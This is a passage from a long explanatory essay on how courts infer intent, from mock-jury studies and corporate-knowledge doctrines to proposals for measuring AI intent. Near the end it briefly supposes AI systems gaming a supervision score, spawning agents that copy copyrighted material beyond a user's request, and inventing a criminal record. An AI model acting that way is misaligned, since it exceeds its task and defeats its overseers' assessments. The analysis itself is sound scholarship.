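Later work mostly supports the model but limits it. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes an experiment in which a weak defense story led to more guilty verdicts than no defense story. Hastie also asked 20 students to think aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative, and three organized their thinking around the legal requirements. Only one fully considered every requirement. The model seems to fit less well when people must give an opinion after each block of evidence, which real jurors do not have to do.

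Stories can also change how jurors see the evidence. Dan Simon and colleagues found in 2004 that, as people moved toward a verdict, they came to rate ambiguous evidence as supporting it, even when the items were unrelated. A juror who decides that a shopkeeper knew his phones were stolen may then find the missing receipt more suspicious, and so count the other clues twice.

### Can people apply the legal categories?

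Early studies gave conflicting results on whether people can tell the legal mental states apart. In 1992 Laurence Severance and colleagues found that 46 students could reliably distinguish only intent from negligence, and that reading the legal definitions did not help. Paul Robinson and John Darley later found that people assigned more punishment at each step from negligence to knowledge. But their participants read every version of the same incident, which made the differences obvious.

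In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each person only one version of an incident. They wrote 150 short scenarios about a man called John, most of whose acts harmed someone, and stated what he was thinking. A reckless John, for instance, was aware of a substantial risk that he would cause a death. People generally recognized purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, but they could not reliably tell knowing from reckless conduct, and they did not consistently punish knowing conduct more. The difficulty remained when much the same team clarified the wording in 2014.

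Real jurors are not told what the defendant was thinking. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) removed the sentence revealing John's thoughts from its scenarios, so people had to infer what he knew from the facts. The study used nine offenses, including drug smuggling and selling alcohol to a minor. The table describes the smuggling scenarios, but its percentages are averages for all nine offenses. The answers the researchers thought fitted best are in bold.

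| What happened | Knowing | Reckless | Negligent | Blameless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John looked inside the bag of drugs and put it in his trunk | **81%** | 12% | 6% | 1% |
| His uncle, who knew drug dealers, paid him $100 to carry a bag and said with a wink that it was coffee | 28% | **40%** | 30% | 2% |
| His uncle gave him a gift-wrapped package and called it a birthday present | 8% | 28% | **53%** | 11% |
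| His uncle secretly hid drugs in his car while he slept | 3% | 4% | 20% | **74%** |

People mostly agreed about John's mental state when his own conduct revealed what he knew. When they had to infer it from his uncle's behavior, they split almost evenly among three mental states. This split is partly reasonable, because a wink from his uncle might have convinced John or only made him suspicious.

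However, the mistakes more often overstated John's culpability than understated it. In the scenarios designed to show negligence, 36% of participants thought that he knew or suspected the truth, while 11% thought him blameless. Creim and Burrow (2025), in *The Psychology and the Mens Rea of Purpose (and Goals)*, report that people across this research most often err in the same direction, choosing a more culpable mental state than the facts support. Hindsight may contribute, since everyone in the 2018 experiments learned that the suspicious fact was true.

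### Knowing and merely suspecting

Ginther and colleagues then tested whether the distinction between knowledge and recklessness affected verdicts. They told people that John thought there was "a good chance" that the bag contained drugs, or gave them a similar clue. When asked to name John's mental state, 58% chose recklessness and 18% chose knowledge.

Other participants decided whether John was guilty under a law that mentioned no mental state. Fewer than half convicted when he was negligent, but 82% did when he was reckless and 88% when the researchers said he knew. Most people therefore seemed to think that John deserved punishment even if he only suspected.

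The researchers next told a new group that the law required knowledge, and defined that term. This made almost no difference, and 81% still convicted the reckless John. In a final experiment, people gave a verdict under the same law and then named John's mental state. This time 33% said he knew, up from 18%.

Ginther and colleagues suggest that people who think a defendant deserves punishment tend to conclude that the defendant had the mental state the law requires. This can explain only part of the result, because if about 81% convicted in the final experiment too, at least 48% of participants convicted a man they did not classify as knowing. These participants may have ignored the law, misunderstood it or not paid attention to it.

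Real jurors might not do the same, for two reasons. The researchers did not tell participants that the prosecution had to prove knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt, and they expected that this instruction would change the results. The Model Penal Code also treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a person could defensibly count a strong enough suspicion as knowledge. But "a good chance" is weaker than a high probability, and whether a courier goes to prison may depend on the difference.

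#### Mentioning recklessness

A judge may be able to make "knowingly" clearer by telling jurors what it excludes. *Contrasting Guilty Minds* (Mott and Solomon, 2026) used a scenario based on a real case in which a car thief, fleeing the police, drove the wrong way down a highway and killed another driver. Participants were told that the thief caused the death knowingly only if he was aware that it was practically certain.

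When the only choices were "knowingly" and "not knowingly", 73% said he caused the death knowingly. When they could choose "recklessly" instead, only 17% did. Forcing people to pick one label might exaggerate the effect, so the researchers also asked a separate yes-or-no question about each. When people were also asked about recklessness, 34% said he acted knowingly, compared with 58% when they weren't. In a later experiment, mentioning recklessness in the instructions lowered the share who said "knowingly", even though people couldn't choose "recklessly".

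This seems at odds with the 2018 experiments, in which people read definitions of recklessness and negligence and still convicted. The results may differ because Mott and Solomon asked what the driver's mental state was, whereas Ginther and colleagues asked whether John was guilty. A clearer definition can help people identify a mental state without making them willing to acquit. Criminal juries usually announce only a verdict, so a court would not discover that jurors had identified the mental state correctly and convicted anyway.

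### Bad side effects and bad people

Jurors' judgments of intention can also depend on whether a result was good or bad. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who hears that a profitable program will harm the environment, says he does not care about the environment, and approves the program. In this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the program would help the environment instead, and he was equally indifferent, fewer than one in four said he helped it intentionally.

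The effect is robust. Many Labs 2, an international project that repeated 28 psychology experiments and failed to reproduce about half of them, reproduced this one in 2018 with nearly 8,000 participants. Its meaning is less certain. Knobe thinks moral judgment is part of how people ordinarily understand intentional action. Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle found in 2010 that when people can choose a more exact description, most say the chairman harmed the environment knowingly.

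There is also a good reason to treat the two chairmen differently. Someone who learns that his plan will do harm has a reason to change it, which he wouldn't have if he learned of a benefit. If he carries on anyway, he shows that he is willing to accept the harm. But accepting harm is different from aiming at it, so the Knobe effect is most worrying for crimes that require purpose, as attempted murder usually does.

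The severity of a harm also affects judgments of intent. In 2017 Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde gave problems like Knobe's to a small group of French judges. The judges were more likely to call a harmful side effect intentional when the harm was worse, although its severity did not change what the person causing it had wanted or known. Legal training evidently does not remove this bias, but it may help in other ways. Mott and Solomon cite research by Kevin Tobia in which people with legal education applied narrower definitions of mental states than people without it.

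Knowing the outcome can also make a danger seem more obvious. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city's decision whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged the risk in advance thought the city should pay. More than half of those who knew that a flood had followed thought the city was negligent for not paying. The study concerned negligence, but jurors who overestimate how obvious a danger was could also conclude too easily that a defendant must have noticed it.

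A defendant's character can have a similar influence. In a 2006 experiment that resembles the case of Jim Smith and the policeman on his car, Thomas Nadelhoffer compared two drivers who each killed a man by shaking him off a moving car. One was a thief escaping a police officer, and the other was an innocent man escaping a carjacker. People were more likely to say that the thief had killed intentionally, and also that he had killed knowingly. Part of this difference may be sensible, since a thief might care less about the man's life, but the difference over knowledge is hard to justify that way because both drivers could see the same danger.

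### Slow-motion video

Even when jurors can watch an act on video, the playback speed can affect what they infer about intent. Eugene Caruso and colleagues (2016) showed people surveillance footage of a fatal shooting, or replays of violent contact in American football. Those who watched in slow motion thought the act more intentional than those who watched at normal speed, partly because they felt the person had had more time to act, even when they knew how many seconds had really passed.

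Showing the footage at both speeds reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. That matters because Pennsylvania's highest court had allowed slowed footage at the murder trial of a man who shot a Philadelphia police officer, partly because jurors had also seen it at normal speed. In 2018, Jochim Spitz and colleagues found that elite soccer referees gave harsher penalties after watching fouls in slow motion. The referees were judging seriousness as well as intent, so the study supports the original finding but does not exactly replicate it.

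Slow motion can help jurors see which hand held a gun or who moved first, but they should use footage at normal speed instead to judge whether someone had time to think. Camera position can also affect judgments of intent. Caruso and other researchers reported in 2019 that people judged a police officer's act less intentional when they saw it through the officer's body camera than through a dashboard camera, partly because the officer was less visible in the body camera footage.

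### Do real trials correct these mistakes?

Defenders of juries can fairly object that judging a case from a paragraph read online differs from serving on a jury. Jurors hear both sides explain the evidence, receive instructions on reasonable doubt and have to persuade one another. They also know that the defendant may go to prison.

Some evidence supports this defense. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided some 3,500 criminal cases that juries were trying. Judge and jury agreed about three-quarters of the time, and when they disagreed the jury was usually more lenient. A smaller study of trials in 2000 and 2001 found a similar rate of agreement. These findings make it unlikely that real juries convict as readily as the people in the 2018 experiments. They do not show that juries identify mental states correctly, because most of the cases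 did not depend only on intent and judges can share jurors' biases.

Judges may also reason by building stories. Hastie and Pennington observed four trial judges doing so as they considered two of the mock cases. The judges paid more attention than jurors to credibility and to weak inferences, but often reached a verdict by comparing the case with one they remembered. Four judges are too few to establish a general difference between judges and jurors.

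The evidence on deliberation is mixed. Shari Diamond and colleagues studied recordings of 50 real civil juries in Arizona and found that jurors discussed their instructions seriously and made mostly accurate statements about the law. In a 1989 homicide experiment by Phoebe Ellsworth, mock jurors were good at correcting one another's mistakes about the facts but much worse at correcting mistakes about the law. Errors in defining mental states are among the hardest legal mistakes for jurors to correct, because a wrong definition can sound like common sense.

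Discussion works best against mistakes that only a few jurors make. If most of them share a bias, it can make matters worse. Kalven and Zeisel found that the side with a majority on the first vote won in about nine cases out of ten. Suppose that each of twelve jurors independently has a probability $p$ of thinking that the fleeing driver acted knowingly. The chance that at least seven think so at the start is

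$$\sum_{k=7}^{12}\binom{12}{k}p^k(1-p)^{12-k}$$

The chance is about 61% if we use the 58% that Mott and Solomon found when nobody mentioned recklessness, and about 7% if we use the 34% they found when people also answered a question about recklessness. A 24-point difference for individual jurors becomes a 54-point difference for juries before deliberation begins.

Judges can reduce that risk by defining recklessness even when a conviction requires knowledge. They could also ask jurors to record which mental state they found before giving a verdict. That would reveal some cases in which jurors convicted on suspicion alone, although jurors who wanted to convict could still write "knowledge".

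## How do courts find intent and knowledge in a company?

Jurors can assume that a person had some state of mind, but a company has no mind of its own, so the law must first define whose thoughts count as the company's, or what can take their place. Legal systems have chosen different rules, so a company can be guilty in one country and innocent in another on the same evidence.

A simplified version of a Boston case from the 1980s shows the problem. American banks must report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer regularly cashes three $5,000 checks at once, withdrawing $15,000. The teller knows what he withdraws but thinks the rule applies to single checks. A trainer at headquarters knows that checks cashed together count as one withdrawal but has never heard of this customer. A filing clerk knows that the branch has sent no reports about him but doesn't know that it should have.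 None of the three employees has committed the crime of willfully failing to report, because it requires knowing of the duty and intending to disregard it.

### One guilty employee

The basic American rule is vicarious liability. If an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, the employee's state of mind counts as the company's. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this rule in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Railroad managers had secretly refunded part of the published freight rate to sugar shippers. The railroad objected that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders. The Court replied that companies carried on most of the country's interstate business, and that the law could hardly control them if only individuals could be guilty.

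A company can be vicariously liable for the crime of a junior employee, even one who disobeyed orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld a hotel company's conviction because a purchasing agent had threatened to boycott a supplier, even though his manager had told him not to. But vicarious liability cannot apply to the imagined bank, because none of its employees has a guilty mind to attribute to it.

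### Adding up what employees know

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit allowed jurors to combine employees' knowledge when deciding what a company knew. On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, had handed a teller between two and four checks, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know" within the scope of their jobs. The bank objected that this instruction let jurors convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court answered that large companies divide knowledge among their employees and cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had combined that knowledge.

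One argument for this rule is that a company decides who learns what. If only an individual's knowledge counted, it could protect itself by keeping its employees ignorant of one another's work, much as a willfully blind courier avoids looking in the trunk. But the larger a company is, the less its collective knowledge reveals. Suppose that a bank has 100 employees, that three facts together show a duty to report, and that each employee independently has a one-in-ten chance of knowing each fact. The probability that at least one employee knows all three is

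$$1-(1-0.1^3)^{100}\approx 0.10$$

whereas the probability that each fact is known to somebody is

$$(1-0.9^{100})^3\approx 0.9999$$

Such a bank almost always "knows" collectively, but nine times out of ten nobody in it does.

#### Why intent is harder to add up

Adding up knowledge still makes some sense, because people can divide information and later combine it. If the teller, the trainer and the clerk met for five minutes, they would realize from information the bank already had that it should be reporting the withdrawals. Their intentions do not combine in the same way. The teller wants to shorten the line, the trainer wants to finish her course and the clerk wants to go home. Meeting would not give them a shared wish to break the law, and they would probably file the report.

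The trial judge in the Boston case told jurors they could find that the bank had acted willfully if one employee had, or if its failure to report resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". The judge did not ask them to combine different employees' intentions. There was evidence for both grounds. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report one because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees speculated that he was a bookie. On August 7, 1984, law enforcement officers told the branch that his transactions were reportable, when it still had eight days to report the latest one on time. The bank reported nothing until the following May, after a grand jury subpoena.

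The jury acquitted McDonough, Murphy and another head teller, but convicted the bank. The jury may therefore have relied on organizational indifference, although it could also have decided that some other employee acted willfully. Indifference is closer to recklessness than to purpose. The First Circuit accepted it because the Supreme Court had defined willfulness under some regulatory statutes as disregard for the law and indifference to its requirements. The case is therefore weak support for convicting a company of a crime that requires purpose, such as attempted fraud.

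Other courts have limited the collective theory. In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York* (1990), a federal trial judge held that employees' knowledge could be combined, but not their specific intent. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil case, the government accused a contractor of hiding conflicts of interest while advising the nuclear regulator. The D.C. Circuit rejected a collective knowledge instruction because it allowed jurors to find fraud by combining pieces of innocent knowledge from employees who had never been in contact.

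A trial judge was more willing to use the theory against Pacific Gas & Electric, whose pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people. He reasoned that a company with a legal duty to prevent violations can be found to have willfully disregarded that duty if its employees' combined knowledge shows that it failed to meet it. This limit seems sensible because the duty gives the company a reason to bring the information together.

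### The directing mind and the senior manager

English law traditionally looked only at the people who directed the company. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971), a store had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf. The offense did not require intent, but Tesco had a defense if it had taken reasonable care and the fault was "another person's". Tesco blamed the store manager. The House of Lords agreed that he was another person, because only the board and those to whom it had delegated full control of some part of the business could count as the company itself.

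Under this identification rule, a small company is much easier to convict than a large one, because the owner of a business like a corner shop usually works there in person. In 1990, a judge stopped the manslaughter trial of a P&O ferry company whose ship, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, had sailed with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Several people had been careless, but the judge would not add their faults together, and prosecutors could not show that any one directing mind was guilty.

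Parliament has since extended organizations' liability to crimes committed by their senior managers. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 did this for economic crimes from December 26, 2023 (HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability*), and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 then applied the rule to every offense. According to Wallace's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, section 250 applies across the United Kingdom when a senior manager commits an offense within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives the starting date as June 29, 2026.

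Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing the organization's activities or in deciding how to manage them. The job title therefore matters less than what the person does. The new rule still requires one individual to commit the whole offense, including its mental element. The rule would apply to a bank whose head of retail operations told branches not to report good customers, but not to one whose senior managers knew nothing of the problem.

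### Corporate culture

Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995 allows prosecutors to prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness without finding a guilty individual. They must show that the company expressly or impliedly authorized or permitted the offense. They can do this by proving that its culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaking the relevant law, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or just one part of it. The Code also lets courts add together the conduct of several employees, but only to prove negligence.

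These provisions deal directly with a company whose written rules forbid what its managers reward. But failing to maintain a good culture sounds more like negligence than intention, and a company's culture at a particular time is hard to prove. Prosecutors have rarely used the provisions, and the Law Commission declined to recommend a similar rule for England.

The table applies each rule to the imagined bank.

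| Rule | Did the bank willfully fail to report? |
|---|---|
| American vicarious liability | No, because no employee did |
| Collective knowledge | It knew of the duty, but prosecutors must also prove willfulness, for example through flagrant indifference |
| English directing mind | No, because none of the three employees directs the bank |
| UK senior manager rule | No, unless a senior manager committed the offense |
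| Australian corporate culture | Possibly, if the branch tolerated unreported withdrawals or the bank did not maintain a culture of reporting them |

### Fraud complaints and the *Tellabs* test

Investors who sue a company for securities fraud must prove scienter, the guilty knowledge or intent that fraud requires. A 1995 statute requires their complaint to state facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, usually before they can obtain the company's internal documents. In *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the inference must be "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference" of innocence. A judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, considers them together and compares the explanations, ruling for the investors on this issue if the two are equally compelling.

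Justice Antonin Scalia thought a tie should not be enough. If a jade falcon disappears from a room that only A and B could enter, he wrote, nobody would say there was a strong inference that B took it. His reading fits the word "strong" better. The majority's test is easier to defend as a rule about complaints, since investors whose complaints pass must still prove at trial that scienter is more likely than not.

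Tellabs made equipment for fiber-optic networks. From December 2000, its chief executive, Richard Notebaert, assured investors that demand was strong for its main product, the TITAN 5500, and for its successor, the 6500. In June 2001 the company disclosed a large fall in revenue. Its shares, which had traded as high as $67, fell below $16. The investors' complaint, which drew on 27 confidential sources, alleged that Tellabs had shipped customers 5500s they had not ordered, and that customers returned so many that the company had to lease extra storage space.

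The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Seventh Circuit, where Judge Richard Posner compared the explanations in 2008. The innocent one was that senior managers had made careless mistakes because their subordinates gave them false information. Posner found this very hard to believe, because the two products were as important to Tellabs as Windows was to Microsoft. The investors did not allege that Notebaert had profited by selling shares, which slightly favored innocence, but the Supreme Court had held that a complaint need not allege a motive, and the case went ahead.

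Posner reasoned that at least one senior person must have known the truth, even if the investors could not yet say who. He did not add together what different employees knew. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, he wrote, someone who approved the announcement would surely have known that it was false. This inference is much safer than collective knowledge because it still attributes the knowledge to an actual person. It would not help against the imagined bank, where nobody knew.

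### Reading intent from a system

The Australian law professor Elise Bant has proposed a theory, "systems intentionality", that finds a company's state of mind in its systems, policies and practices. In *Catching the Corporate Conscience*, she contrasts it with the identification rule and other approaches that attribute an individual's thoughts to the company. *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (Bant 2025) says that companies manifest their states of mind in two senses, because a system both reveals an intention and puts it into effect. The relevant system is the one the company follows in everyday practice, not the one in its official manual. If a bank's manual requires reports but its software treats every check separately, and managers keep the software after learning of the problem, the system is evidence that the bank intends not to report.

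The most important test of the theory was the High Court of Australia's decision in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Captain Cook College sold online courses for up to A$20,000. The government paid the fees as loans to the students, who owed the money even if they never studied. The college recruited mainly through agents, who earned a 20% commission once a student passed the deadline for withdrawing without debt.

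Some agents misled people or enrolled them in courses they could not do. As safeguards, the college's staff phoned applicants without the agent present, and the college withdrew students it could not contact before the deadline. Agents complained that enrollment was difficult, and revenue fell. On September 7, 2015, the college replaced the call with one that the agent started and attended, and it stopped withdrawing students it could not contact. Monthly revenue from the loan scheme rose from A$326,125 in August to about A$18.9 million in December. Of roughly 6,000 students who enrolled after the change and passed the first deadline, 86.5% never logged in to the learning system.

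A regulator sued the college for unconscionable conduct. The college argued that it had not intended the risks to materialize. Justice Michelle Gordon, citing Bant, wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems", and inferred that the college intended the foreseeable result of removing its safeguards. Justice James Edelman reasoned that a company can have an intention that no individual in it holds. He accepted that misled and unsuitable students were not the college's ultimate aim, but found that they were its chosen means of increasing profit.

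The evidence supports that conclusion better for some students than for others. Keeping unreachable students past the deadline could raise revenue only if there were such students. But the college did not need its agents to commit misconduct, since it would have earned just as much if they had honestly found thousands of willing and capable students. The evidence is therefore better proof that the college foresaw and accepted the agents' misconduct than that it aimed at it.

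The case also relied on evidence beyond the system itself. An audit of a partner that lacked these safeguards had found that about 85% of the students who passed the deadline never logged in. Senior staff had discussed that audit, and one manager had warned the chief executive in August 2015 to keep the checks. Removing a safeguard after seeing what happens without it is much stronger evidence of intent than running a harmful system that nobody had designed for a purpose or examined since. The theory would be harder to apply to such a system, which might show only that the company was badly run.

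The High Court dismissed the college's appeal but did not adopt Bant's whole theory. Gordon and Edelman were two of seven judges. Chief Justice Stephen Gageler and Justice Jayne Jagot rejected the argument about intention because it relied on an incomplete account of the facts. Bant thinks that two more judges arguably endorsed Gordon's analysis. She told general readers that the court had endorsed her model (*The game is up for corporate fraudsters*), but in her academic article she accepts that the endorsement was partial and limited to the issues in the case, which were civil. Edelman expected the principles to affect criminal law too, but the decision does not require criminal courts to treat a system as proof of intent.

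### Whose knowledge is behind an automated trade?

When a computer program carries out a company's transactions, there may be no employee who knows about them as they happen. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's prices. As the number of orders fell, the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency Ethereum for them at the best price available.

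That price came from B2C2, whose director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ethereum for when there were too few other orders. The market rate was about 0.04, so B2C2 sold at roughly 250 times that rate and received more than 3,000 Bitcoin. Quoine canceled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. One of Quoine's defenses was mistake, which can undo a contract if one side knew the other was mistaken about its terms.

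The court rejected the defense by four votes to one. The majority thought there had been no mistake about the terms, since both programs had worked as designed, but it also considered what B2C2 knew. Because B2C2's program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, the majority looked to the state of mind of Boonen, who wrote it. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit that. Anything he learned after writing the program but before the trades would count too, because otherwise a programmer could discover a fault and profit by leaving the program running.

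The trial judge found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a sale at that price was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. The majority accepted these findings and concluded that he had neither the knowledge nor the plan.

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought it unrealistic to require a programmer to foresee that every trade at a given price would be a mistake. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and he argued that traders had not agreed to be bound by an obvious malfunction.

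Mance and the majority both relied on an email that Boonen sent Quoine early the next morning, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance thought it showed that Boonen recognized the error at once. The majority thought it came too late to show what he knew before the trades, and that a man who had set a trap would not have reacted that way. The email is good evidence for both points, because Boonen could have been surprised by the trades and still have known immediately that something had gone wrong.

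Mance's approach may well be fairer when a court can reverse a windfall without harming anyone else. But it would be a poor test of criminal knowledge, because it treats a trader as knowing what he would have realized if he had been watching. The majority's question is closer to the one a criminal court asks, but it works only if the programmer could predict what the program would do. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

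## What would it mean for an AI system to have intent?

People who ask whether an AI system intended something may be asking any of three questions. A Swiss case in Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) shows how the answers can differ. A program called the Random Darknet Shopper bought objects at random from hidden online markets for an art exhibition, including some Ecstasy tablets. A prosecutor wanted to bring charges but dropped the matter once satisfied that nobody would sell or take the drugs.

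- **Did a person use the system with intent?** Whoever sent the program to markets full of drugs may well have foreseen that it would buy some.
- **Should the law treat the system as if it had intent?** This is a choice about policy, and no fact about the program settles it.
- **Does the system have goals that explain and predict its behavior?** The program chose at random, so buying Ecstasy in particular served no goal.

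Courtroom methods for inferring intent could help most with the question of what goals the system has, because that is a question of fact about the system.

### The developer's intent and the system's

Someone who deliberately uses an AI system to commit a crime is no less guilty for using a machine. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, describes how the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy would treat this case like that of an owner who orders a dog to attack, where the owner is the criminal and the dog is an innocent agent.

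The difficult case is what Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch call a "hard AI crime", where a system learns by itself, with no instruction from anyone, to do something that would be criminal if a person did it with the required mental state. Ashton points out that the law on accomplices doesn't cover this case, because an accomplice must ordinarily have helped someone else commit a crime, and an AI system cannot legally commit one.

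Bathaee (2018) argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that legal tests of intent fail when AI systems are opaque. Lawyers can cross-examine a person and read their emails, but a system trained on huge amounts of data may give no reasons for what it does. If its developers could not predict its behavior, that behavior also reveals little about what they intended. Bathaee would keep the ordinary tests where AI only assists a human decision. Where a system acts alone, liability would depend on how transparent it was, what limits people had placed on it and how closely they had watched it.

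This argument is stronger for purpose than for knowledge. Suppose a company tests a delivery robot 20 times, sees it ram a locked gate in 18 of the tests and sells it anyway. The company may wish the robot didn't do this, but it knows that customers' gates will break. If managers instead canceled the tests because an engineer had warned them what the tests would show, a court could consider willful blindness. A system's goals can therefore be evidence of what its developer foresaw without being the developer's own goals. A person can also have a goal that the system lacks, as when a fraudster loads a chatbot with false prices and the chatbot repeats them.

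### What the law could do instead

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that the law either presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, or hold the people who design and use them to an objective standard such as reasonable care. Neither approach requires finding a mental state in the machine. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, a court would consider whether its designers had been careless, not whether the chatbot knew the statement was false. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) cites a similar Canadian decision, in which a tribunal held an airline liable for information its chatbot had made up, without needing to decide what the chatbot had intended.

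Presuming that a program intends foreseeable consequences resembles the rule in *DPP v Smith*, which Parliament abolished for human defendants. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law examines what people actually thought in order to protect their liberty and avoid frightening them out of innocent speech and action. Programs have no liberty to protect and are not frightened. This is a good answer in civil cases, including their two examples, defamation and copyright. In a criminal case, the defendant would still be a person or a company. If a court convicted a developer of a crime that requires purpose on the ground that the program was unreasonably dangerous, it would repeat the mistake in *Smith*.

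In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, the conduct could then be attributed to developers, users or others.

Abbott and Sarch considered whether the law should punish AI systems themselves. As Ashton describes their argument, a system might show a culpable disregard for other people's interests if it had goals, gathered information, formed strategies and broke legal requirements it was aware of. But they mostly resisted the idea, and preferred civil liability and modest changes to the criminal law that governs people. That seems right, at least for now, because a fine has no effect on a program that owns nothing, and a developer can retrain or delete a dangerous system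 without a conviction.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Two proposals from 2026 would measure something like intent. One of them, Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency*, uses a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to use all three as evidence of human fault. In their main example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other AI agents that copy vast amounts of copyrighted material. Examining how the system pursued its task could show which company's design choices led to the copying. The system's behavior would be poor evidence that the user wanted any copying, because the request was innocent.

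In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions unprompted), persistence over time and coherence. The average places a system at one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer supervision. Their hypothetical contract-drafting system scores about 3, which puts it at the second-highest level, and they suggest that a lawyer should approve its key clauses.

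The average can mislead, because a system that anticipated nothing, scoring 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else, would still average 3.2 and reach the same level. The score also describes a system's general ability to pursue goals, not what it was pursuing when it inserted a particular clause. Chiappetta and Mahari present the test as an unvalidated proposal and accept that systems might game it.

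### Would it have acted the same way anyway?

A different approach defines the intention behind a particular act. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this definition for AI systems.

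Let $\pi$ be the system's policy, meaning what it does in each situation, and $U$ its utility, a measure of how well things turn out by its own goals. The system intentionally causes an outcome $O$ if three conditions hold:

1. $O$ belongs to a set of outcomes $Y$, which may contain nothing else, and the actual circumstances belong to a set $W$.
2. The system could have followed some other policy $\hat{\pi}$ for which

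$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right]$$

3. Removing anything from $Y$ or $W$ would make the second condition false.

The left side is the utility the system expects from its actual policy $\pi$. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if, in circumstances $W$, the outcomes in $Y$ were guaranteed to turn out as they do under $\pi$. If the alternative is then at least as good, the system acted as it did in order to bring about those outcomes.

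Suppose a delivery robot rams a locked garden gate, breaks it open, drives in and leaves a parcel. The crash wakes a baby next door. The robot gains 10 points for the delivery and loses 1 for the battery power used in ramming, so it scores 9. Its alternative was to drive up gently, which would have scored 0 because the gate would have stayed shut.

- **The delivery was the goal.** If the parcel were certain to arrive anyway, driving gently would score 10, which beats 9. The robot intended the delivery.
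- **The broken gate was a means.** If the gate were certain to be broken open anyway, the robot could drive gently through it, deliver the parcel and score 10. It intended to break the gate too.
- **The waking of the baby was a side effect.** If the baby were certain to wake anyway, driving gently would still score 0. The robot did not intend to wake the baby.

A broken gate is not always a means. The table compares three robots that each broke one.

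| Why the gate broke | If the gate were certain to break anyway | If the parcel were certain to arrive on time anyway | Breaking the gate was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training had rewarded the robot for knocking down gates | It would not ram the gate | It would still ram the gate | The goal |
| The gate was locked and the robot rammed it to get in | It would not ram the gate | It would not ram the gate | A means |
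| The gate was open and the robot clipped it while hurrying | It would still hurry | It would slow down | A side effect |

What an AI system intended can depend on how finely someone describes the events. Suppose the impact forces the lock and also splinters the wood. If these count as separate outcomes, the robot that rammed its way in intended to force the lock but not to splinter the wood. If "broken gate" counts as a single outcome, the robot intended all of it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way. Lawyers would recognize the problem, since a burglar could also say he meant to open a door rather than damage it.

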